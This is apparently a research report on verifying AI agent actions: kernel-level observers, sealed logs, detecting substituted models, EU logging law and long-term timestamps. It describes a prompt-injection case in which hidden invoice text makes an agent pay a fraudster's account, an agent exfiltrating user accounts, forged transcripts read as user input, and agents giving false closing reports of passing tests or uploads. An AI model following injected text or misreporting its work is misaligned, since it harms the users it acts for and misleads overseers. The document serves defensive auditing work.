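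Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that replay can't reveal a bug in the approved software, since the trusted copy has the same bug. An auditor who replayed SWE-agent would find no difference, because the replay would drop the same tool calls. But the layer underneath would have logged the messages that contained those calls, so the auditor could still find them by comparing that layer's log with SWE-agent's. Replay would also accept false inputs from the machine itself, such as fake mouse movements that a cheating player could feed into the virtual machine.

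### Watching agents from the operating system

Recent systems also observe from below the harness, but without exact replay. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) places an observer in the Linux kernel, beneath coding agents such as Claude Code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages just before encryption or just after decryption. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections.

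To link each action to the message that led to it, the observer then traces each process back to the agent that started it, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and compares names and commands in the reply with those in the action. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack.

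Three coding tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with the observer running, with an average of 2.9%. The team ran each task only three times in each condition, so these figures are rough. Dai and colleagues name AgentSight as the closest earlier system to theirs. It records the same two kinds of activity, but Zheng and colleagues didn't compare its record with the harness's own log, so their tests don't show how many false or missing entries it would expose.

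*AgentLoupe* (2026), a newer observer, has the kernel number each new prompt and attach that number to the messages and system calls that follow, because timing doesn't reliably connect messages with actions when an agent does several things at once. Another, *Agent-Warden* (2026), tracks processes and files. It treats the whole agent framework as untrusted but assumes that the kernel is sound and uncompromised. An intruder with root access could therefore switch off the observer or falsify its records. If a company suspects its own administrator, records from such an observer are weaker evidence than those from the bank or the model's provider.

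### Other comparisons from 2026

No other team appears to have repeated the *Hearsay* experiments yet, but Dai and colleagues ran some of them as recently as November. The nearest alternatives use a second record for a different purpose. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests agents with simulated services and collects its evidence from channels that the agents can't manipulate, including a log of every tool call and copies of the environment from before and after the run. This should stop an agent from misleading the testers, but the test framework writes the logs, so a fault in the framework could still affect the evidence.

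Other researchers have used the log as the more reliable of two accounts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' closing reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only read files and searched through the tests. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no command to do so. Such comparisons can expose an agent's false report, provided the harness logged everything the agent did. With SWE-agent's incomplete logs, an accurate report could look false.

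*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) provides the clearest sign that the problem extends beyond one harness. It examined public records of agents taking the airline version of TAU-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests. To grade a run, the test software carries out the correct actions and adds them to the same list as the agent's actions. HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, then stored the whole list as the agent's own work. A comparison with the raw logs of the agents' tool calls found the test software's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete correct sequence.

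Nobody intended to deceive anyone, and a seal on the published records would have passed verification. Cutting off the end of each record would not reliably remove the extra actions. They usually come last, but in some runs that ended with a transfer to a human, the harness added a closing message after the grader had finished, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Only a comparison with the raw logs could separate them from the agent's.

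## Would the checks notice a manipulated input or a substituted model?

The checks described so far would miss a manipulated input, and they would notice a substituted model only on a machine that they cover. Suppose nobody changes the lookup tool's configuration file, but at 10:37 the agent opens an invoice that a fraudster has emailed in supplier 118's name. The fraudster has added a line in white text on the white page, invisible to a person, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and asking the reader to pay the new account and remember it. The agent follows both instructions.

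In prompt injection, text that an agent reads as data acts as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that user requests, tool results and files all lead to actions taken with the user's full authority.

Every measurement that morning matches the approved value because the harness, system prompt, lookup tool and model are all unaltered, and the harness seals an accurate entry. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation because it happens in the application and its data. Their runtime sensors might still detect some consequences of an injection. If the hidden line had told the agent to send the supplier list to an unknown server, the check on outgoing connections should have raised an alert. But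 this payment goes to the company's usual bank over the usual connection.

### What the sealed log still shows

If the harness copied the invoice's text into entry 38, the seal protects that text, and an investigator can work backward from the payment. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses a similar procedure to label recorded attacks. It counts a tool call as malicious if the call meets three conditions:

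- It uses a function that the attack needs.
- It comes after the first tool result that contains the injected text.
- The same call, with the same arguments, does not occur when the agent does the task without the attack.

The payment to the new account would meet all three if the agent pays the old account when it gets the same invoice without the hidden line. But the researchers knew what each attack was meant to do, while an investigator has to guess. One comparison also isn't enough, because a second run can differ by chance. Sometimes the injected text can't be found in the record, and the labelling rule makes an exception for successful attacks of this kind.

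The log is much less useful if entry 38 contains only a file name and an amount. If the company still had the email, a hash of the invoice would let the investigator confirm that the invoice in it was the one the agent read. The harness should also record the text it extracted for the model, because the white letters don't show in a picture of the page.

The cause of a wrong payment may be in a much older log. The agent saved the new account number in its memory, so three weeks later it may pay a genuine invoice from supplier 118 to the fraudster. That day's log contains no hostile text, only the remembered account number. If each note in memory includes the number of the log entry in which the agent wrote it, the investigator can trace the account number back to entry 38.

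An unprotected log can deliver an injection. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three command-line agents, and all three loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user when they resumed a saved session. A harness could prevent this by verifying the log's seal before resuming the session, as long as the forger can't make a new seal.

### What MITRE's framework measures in an AI system

Spina and colleagues add several checks for AI systems to their framework. None is designed to detect the hidden line.

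| What the framework checks | How it checks | Why the poisoned invoice passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file | The weights are unaltered |
| The model's source | The publisher signs a list of the weights, settings and tokenizer (which splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model reads) | The model is genuine |
| System prompt, filters and safety policies | The machine hashes the files when it loads them | The line arrives later, in an invoice |
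| Data sources | A signed list names approved databases and document collections, and sensors compare connections with it | The company's mailbox is an approved source |
| The model's running processes | Sensors compare system calls and connections with a normal profile | The payment looks like any other |

The framework also allows for outside services that watch for changes in a model's answers, but it doesn't yet define what they should report.

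These checks are useful against other attacks. If someone deletes the rule "never change a supplier's account without approval" from the system prompt overnight, the prompt's hash won't match in the morning. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in separate files. When programmers write them into the application's code, only the hash of the whole container covers them, so a mismatch doesn't show which rule changed.

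As with expected hashes, the platform sets limits on data sources, and customers can approve their own sources only within those limits. But an approved mailbox can still contain false messages, because anyone can email an invoice to it.

The company could sign its list of tools in the same way. The list should include each tool's description, because the harness passes descriptions to the model, and *Ring-0 by Default* points out that they can contain instructions. A hash would then reveal the change if a tool maker added "send a copy of every invoice to this address" after the company had approved the tool.

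### Parts that are supposed to change

An expected hash works for a file that should stay the same, but much of what guides an agent can legitimately change.

**Memory** has no fixed correct hash, but the company could hash it when a session ends and check that the hash still matches when the next one begins. This would reveal any edits made to the file between sessions. It would not catch the fraudster's account number, though, because the agent wrote it during a session.

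The checks can compare retrieved text with a fixed hash if it comes from a source like a staff handbook, which changes only with each edition, but nobody can have an expected hash for an invoice that has just arrived.

**Generated code** has no approved version either. If the agent writes a short script to add up a column, a rule that allows only listed programs to run would block the script. If the company instead approves the program that runs scripts, a hostile script can run too. Spina and colleagues recommend monitoring what such code does as it runs.

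For all three, the company can record where each change came from and what the agent had read beforehand. An investigator can use these records to trace a change, but someone still has to judge whether it was legitimate.

### Is the company getting the model it pays for?

The invoice company calls its model over the internet, so its own attestation reports don't cover the machine that runs the model. The log contains the name of the model that the harness requested. A reseller could pass the request to a cheaper model and return the reply under the requested model's name, and the sealed log would then contain the wrong name.

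There is good evidence that model substitution happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests), 11 failed tests that try to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an earlier audit tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, a model with public weights, and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with those weights.

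A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model or added its own system prompt. Zhang and colleagues also caution that passing a check once doesn't show that an endpoint will serve the same model later.

### Statistical tests on replies

In the simplest tests, the checker collects only text replies from the endpoint and estimates how likely the claimed model would be to produce them.

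Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed such a test for a provider that replaces only some of the replies. The checker runs its own copy of the claimed model over each reply and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ at that point, and σₜ² is its expected variance. An honest reply should score near zero. A provider's settings shift the scores of all its replies together, so the checker first finds the temperature (a setting for how random the replies are) that best centers the batch on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. An audit failed if there were more than 5 to 8 such replies in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

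The test wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 ordinary endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Closely related models are harder to detect. The test detected long replies from one deployment of the claimed model's previous release at most 7% of the time, even when the old model wrote a quarter of the replies. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

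*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the trouble with system prompts by testing which tools a model picks. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and compares how often it chooses each one with how often a trusted copy does. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models. When providers added system prompts, it wrongly rejected the right model 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

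A dishonest provider might recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The concern is realistic, because a simple classifier that Tian (2026) trained in *Contagious Fingerprints* recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds while mistaking only 1% of real requests for tests.

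#### When the model changes partway through

Tian also studied resellers that use the genuine model for the first four turns of a conversation and then substitute another. This is profitable because the customer resends the whole conversation each time, so later turns cost more. In an eight-turn conversation, the switch saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

A model substituted partway through a conversation is also hard to detect, because it imitates the style of the earlier replies. A text classifier caught 97% of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation under Claude Sonnet's name, but only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's maker, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

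Long conversations also change the answers of untampered models. A Gemma model usually chose 3 when asked for a random digit in a new conversation, but 7 in a long one. A test based on new conversations wrongly flagged Gemma in every long conversation and Sonnet in 28% of them.

Tian's test sends the same conversation to the official model four times and compares those four replies with the reseller's. An honest reseller's reply has a one-in-five chance of looking least like the claimed model, so coming last once is weak evidence of substitution. An honest reseller would come last on four turns in a row once in 625 sessions. Over four turns, the test detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions.

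The official replies must be collected at about the same time as the sessions being tested. When Tian collected them two to four days later, 3 of 24 honest sessions failed. The test also needs a trusted source for the model, so it can expose a reseller that substitutes another model but not a developer that changes its own. Its use for agents is less certain because no tools ran, even in a small pilot that included tool definitions.

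### Why an exact repeat usually fails

With the model's weights, the company could rerun the request and compare the results, but small numerical differences can change the text. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

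These differences have little effect until two possible next tokens have almost equal scores. Then one machine may choose the first and another the second, and the replies can differ from that point on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though the top-scoring token was always chosen. *MarginGate* (2026) found that when batching changes a token, the replacement is usually another leading candidate. The software that runs the model can also affect the reply, and *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measures how far into a reply the outputs of different programs first differ.

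On fixed hardware, special software can remove much of this variation. Otherwise, the checker can give the model the recorded prompt and reply together and compute what the model would have predicted at each position, instead of generating a new reply. Each prediction is then based on the recorded text, so an early disagreement doesn't affect later comparisons. This is also faster than generating a reply, since the model can process all the tokens at once.

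### Recomputing with the same random numbers

Models usually choose tokens partly at random. A common method gives each possible token i a total score

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number. The program picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same seed, which determines the random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

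When the provider's token differs from the checker's own choice, the checker measures how much lower the provider's token scores. A gap of 0.02 could easily be rounding error, while a gap of 6 would be suspicious. Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps almost perfectly distinguished a full-precision model from one compressed to 4 bits per weight. A smaller change, compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

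Sharing the seed makes deception harder. Karvonen and colleagues fooled a simpler test, which measured only the tokens' average surprise, by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the average matched. The same adjustment didn't fool the test that used shared seeds.

#### Room inside the tolerance

The checker has to decide how much variation to accept. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted the differences between two types of GPU for one Qwen model, their test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, though it could when both sides used the same setup. They left another widely used program for running the model out of their main comparison because it differed from the rest about as much as the 8-bit compression did, so accepting it would have meant accepting the compression too.

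Averages understate how much the tolerance matters for an agent. If "approve" and "hold" have nearly equal scores, either might be an honest result, so a dishonest provider could always choose "approve". An average over thousands of tokens can also hide one false account number among sixty invoices, so the checker would have to examine the largest gaps individually.

The method requires the weights, the seed and the provider's exact procedure for choosing tokens. The seed isn't needed for requests at temperature zero, where token choice isn't random, but a provider could then use the genuine model only for those requests.

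### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. They reveal a changed model sooner than the text does, because two models can choose the same token for different internal reasons. Saving all of them would take too much space, so Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, save a compact fingerprint:

1. Every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
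2. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes.
3. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares the values.
4. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in approximate size, or if the finer differences are too large.

Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and a hidden change to the prompt produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but a change that causes only 30 mismatches could pass. Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt changes and slight retraining to be much harder to detect, and a saboteur may need only slight retraining.

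The fingerprints would probably expose the line about supplier 118 if the provider had secretly added it to the prompt. But the line was hidden in the fraudster's invoice, which is part of the prompt that the company sent, so the checker includes it in its own computation and the fingerprints match.

A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the reply, then run the genuine model over it to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this requires the computation a dishonest provider wants to avoid. This is a good answer if the motive is saving money, but an insider who wants to redirect a payment would gladly run the genuine model too. Shared seeds are the better defense against that insider.

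Newer designs need less data or computation for checking. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprints detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its activations with a short code that it can't later change, and the checker asks for proofs about selected layers. The checker doesn't have to rerun the model or own a GPU, but its chance of missing a change depends on which layers it asks about.

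Full mathematical proofs avoid that risk but are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one existing system would take 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it.

| Method | What the checker needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting surprising replies | The model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time for 200 requests |
| Comparing tool choices | A trusted copy of the model, or official access | 1,000 queries to each side |
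| Comparing replies to the same conversation | Official access at the same time | 16 calls, about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet |
| Recomputing with shared random numbers | Weights, seed and sampling procedure | One pass over the text, with no extra work for the provider |
| TOPLOC fingerprints | Weights and the provider's fingerprints | 8 bytes per token, and 81 milliseconds to check a reply from a 13-billion-parameter model |
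| Commitments to activations | The provider's proofs and a trusted initial setup | 0.97% more time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker |

### Attested inference

Most customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they can't recompute anything. The provider could instead run the model inside a TEE and give them a signed report of the loaded code and weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. They see TEEs as a possible way to prove integrity, with trade-offs between security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt them.

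The hash of a weight file is the same on every machine, so the comparison needs no tolerance for rounding errors that could mask an altered weight. But the customer needs an expected hash from the developer and has to trust that it belongs to the advertised model. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, contain no cryptographic link that would establish this. The result also depends on the TEE withstanding the attacks that have already broken several TEEs.

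Recomputation can also expose a fault in approved software, which attestation would not detect. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Recomputing the replies with a separate, correct program could have exposed the bug, and Anthropic could run that check itself because it has the weights.

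## What must be logged by law, and how long does the proof last?

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to produce logs, but its two articles on logging don't require anyone to seal those logs. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system has become a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops or sells the system, and by the deployer, which uses it.

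The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

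None of this applies yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
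- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Paying suppliers isn't one of those fields, so the invoice company probably has no duty under Article 12. If it used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would probably have that duty from December 2027.

### Does the law require a seal?

Neither article mentions hashes, signatures, tampering or completeness. Article 12 requires records of events relevant to its purposes, not everything the agent did. A text file that an administrator can edit would meet this wording, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules might lead a provider to protect it better. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A firm could therefore comply with it and still be unable to show that a person approved every external email.

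Other rules are stricter. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven laws, standards and guidelines, and concluded that all of them require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. But they quote supporting passages from only four, which don't include the AI Act. The passage from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns lists of software components and vulnerability reports, not logs. The other three sources are the payment-card standard, the US government's rules for cloud services, and an American auditing standard for service companies.

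Some of these rules also require longer retention. The payment-card standard requires twelve months, with three months of logs immediately available. The US cloud rules require twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in cheaper, slower storage. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least twelve months for agent records, twice the AI Act's minimum.

### Standards that are still drafts

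The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act. If the European Commission recognises the final version, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Following the current draft, marked by the prefix "prEN", does not create that presumption.

ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, is an international counterpart. Birkholz and colleagues listed it in February 2026 as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a text. In October, Zhao wrote that standards bodies were still drafting their guidance on logging. Zhao found that the available drafts cover what a system should record or enable, but leave others to decide which records would settle a particular claim.

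The clearest requirement to seal logs comes from an IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. An IETF working group has adopted it, and a successor called AIMS has replaced it. The July text (short title *AI-Auth*, 2026) states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". As Zhao points out, a "MUST" in an IETF draft binds anyone who implements the draft but creates no legal duty.

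The draft leaves many choices to the operator. It names no sealing mechanism, so a hash chain without an outside anchor would arguably satisfy it. Each organisation also sets its own retention period, policy format and criteria for compliance. The minimum contents of an audit event include the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time. Zhao notes that they don't include details such as a payment's recipient. The invoice company's log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent requested a payment at 10:38 and got permission, without recording the account number.

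The proposed format for verifiable agent conversation records is at an earlier stage. Its February version was set to expire on 29 August, and according to slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, it still needed a working group to adopt it. Slides for the 126th meeting propose carrying the records inside vCon, an existing format for storing conversations. The draft defines a signed envelope but also allows unsigned records, and timestamps on individual entries are optional. Operators who sign can do so only when the conversation ends or reaches a defined checkpoint, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected edits.

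The company could also give part of the job to an outside party. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the operator sign each record of an important action and that an independent "evidence custodian" register it. The proposal is another individual draft and expires on 15 October.

### Erasing personal data from a sealed log

A sealed log is meant to reveal deletions, but privacy law may require them. Suppose entry 12 contains the name, address and bank account of a self-employed translator. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If the company deletes entry 12 at the translator's request, the chain breaks just as it did when entry 38 was deleted. An auditor can't tell from the break whether the company was obeying the law or hiding something.

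Agent logs can hold a lot of personal data. Birkholz and colleagues warn that tool results may contain personal data from databases, and that a model's recorded reasoning may include guesses about a user's health or political opinions. They suggest separating personal data from the audit trail, deleting it automatically after the minimum retention period, and keeping a cryptographic commitment in its place.

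In the simplest version, the chain covers a hash of each entry's text instead of the text:

dᵢ = H(mᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || i || dᵢ)

The company stores m₁₂, the text of entry 12, separately. When it erases m₁₂, it keeps d₁₂, so a checker can still recompute h₁₂ and every later hash.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway works much the same way. Each row's hash covers hashes of the content, along with the decision to allow or refuse the tool call. Once a row is older than the retention period, the gateway clears its encrypted content and marks the row as redacted. It never deletes the row, so the chain still verifies. It also records each redaction in the chain, so an administrator can't quietly pass off a cover-up as routine erasure.

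Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", which usually means destroying an encryption key. But aiAuthZ encrypts all its sensitive fields under one master key, and destroying it would make every record unreadable, so the gateway removes the encrypted content instead. An old database backup would still contain the translator's details in encrypted form, and the master key could still decrypt them.

To erase one entry by destroying a key, the company has to encrypt each entry under a separate key and compute the chain over the encrypted text. Destroying the key for entry 12 then makes every copy of that entry unreadable, including those in backups and auditors' files, without changing the chain. The company must also make sure nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives its event keys from a batch key, so the company would have to save the keys for the other events and then destroy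 the batch key too.

#### What erasure leaves behind

A hash can give away short or predictable text. Suppose someone knows everything in entry 12 except the amount, which was below 10,000 euros. There are only a million possible amounts, counting cents, and an ordinary computer can hash a million candidates in about a second. The one that produces d₁₂ is the translator's fee. The usual defense is to add a long random number, rᵢ, before hashing:

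dᵢ = H(rᵢ || mᵢ)

Erasing r₁₂ along with the text makes guessing the text infeasible. But then, if the translator later produces a copy of the invoice entry in a dispute, nobody can use d₁₂ to confirm that it is genuine.

The rest of the row stays readable. In aiAuthZ, the fact and outcome of every decision remain provable after erasure. The gateway also records a reason for each decision, such as "path_denied" followed by the file name. If an agent tried to open a file named after an employee's medical condition, the reason would contain personal data. The IETF's identity draft requires the name of the user behind each action, which is personal data when the user is a person.

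Companies also have to plan for erasure before they sign a record. If one signature covers a whole conversation, removing a single message invalidates the signature. The vCon slides therefore recommend storing each tool call separately if the operator expects to remove or disclose parts of the record.

### How proof gets older

Suppose supplier 118 sues the company in 2029 over the payments that went to the wrong account, and the company produces its signed log from 2026. The company has since retired the signing key, and a thief stole a copy of it in 2028. Birkholz and colleagues advise rejecting anything signed after such a theft. But the signer supplies the dates in the log, so the thief could forge a log and date it 2026. The company could also disown a genuine but embarrassing log by claiming that the thief forged it.

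An outside timestamp from 2026 would settle both points, because it would show that the signed log existed before the theft. But most timestamps are themselves signatures, so they also become less reliable over time. The timestamp authority's key will expire, and someone may eventually find a way to forge signatures made with its algorithm.

The company therefore has to renew the timestamp while the old one is still sound:

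1. On the day of the run, the authority signs the log's last hash, h₆₀, using algorithm A. Call this timestamp T₁.
2. Before A becomes unsafe, the company combines h₆₀ and T₁, hashes them, and has an authority sign the result with a stronger algorithm, B. This is T₂.
3. Before B becomes unsafe, the company repeats the process with T₂.

As a formula, where t₂ is the time of renewal,

T₂ = Sign_B(t₂ || H(h₆₀ || T₁))

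A judge who trusts B can conclude that T₁ existed at t₂. If nobody could forge A's signatures at t₂, T₁ is genuine, so the log existed in 2026. If the company renews after A has been broken, T₂ proves very little, because someone could have forged T₁ the day before.

Signing h₆₀ again doesn't help if the hash function is so weak that someone can construct a false log with the same h₆₀. The company has to hash the log's full contents with a new function before the old one fails. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, describes both kinds of renewal.

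This complicates erasure, because the company can't rehash text that it has cleared. It can rehash d₁₂, but after the old hash function fails, someone could invent a text for entry 12 that matches d₁₂. If the company destroyed only the key, it can still rehash the encrypted text, but the translator's privacy then depends on the encryption staying secure for as long as any copy exists.

New algorithms can weaken too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, discovered by AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to get good at such attacks,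 because organisations are already replacing their older public-key algorithms and can test the new ones harder.

### The December 2026 announcement

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer US algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

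Both companies nevertheless moved up their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft had supported the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

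It is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect signatures, hashes or something else. The advice to switch to the post-quantum standards suggests that they are in public-key cryptography, because those standards replace public-key algorithms, including the common signature schemes, but not hash functions. The invoice company can't tell whether its own signature algorithm is affected, but it can work out which parts of its evidence would be weakened if the algorithm were.

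| Part of the evidence | What it rests on | What a forger could do if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Links between entries, and tree proofs | Hash | Replace an entry without breaking the chain |
| Keyed codes with evolving keys | Hash and a secret key | Recover earlier keys and rewrite old entries |
| Signed entries | Signature and hash | Sign false entries in the company's name |
| Timestamps and transparency-log receipts | Signature and hash | Backdate a false log |
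| Attestation reports | Chip maker's signatures, and hashes of the software | Pass off a doctored machine as an approved one |
| Blockchain anchors | Hash, and the signatures that control accounts | Post anchors from the company's account |
| Last hash, held by the bank | Hash and the bank's honesty | Present a false log that matches the bank's copy |

A broken hash function would do more damage, because signatures normally cover a hash of the data rather than the data itself. If someone can only find two texts with the same hash, the main danger is that a dishonest company will prepare two versions of an entry before sealing one. Changing an entry that someone else wrote and sealed takes a much stronger attack.

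A broken signature scheme would leave the hash chain intact. If the bank has held h₆₀ since 11:00 on the day of the run, it can still detect any change to the sixty entries. The chain in aiAuthZ uses only hashes, so a signature break wouldn't affect it either.

The company can protect its existing logs now without knowing which algorithms are weak. It can give its latest hashes to the bank or get new timestamps from an authority that uses the post-quantum standards. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, which the logs already depend on, so it doesn't add a second kind of mathematics that could fail.

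The renewal should also cover the attestation reports from the day of the run. The bank checked them within minutes, when they were hard to forge. By 2029 a forger may have the chip's key or a way to imitate it, and a court would then need evidence that the reports already existed in 2026.
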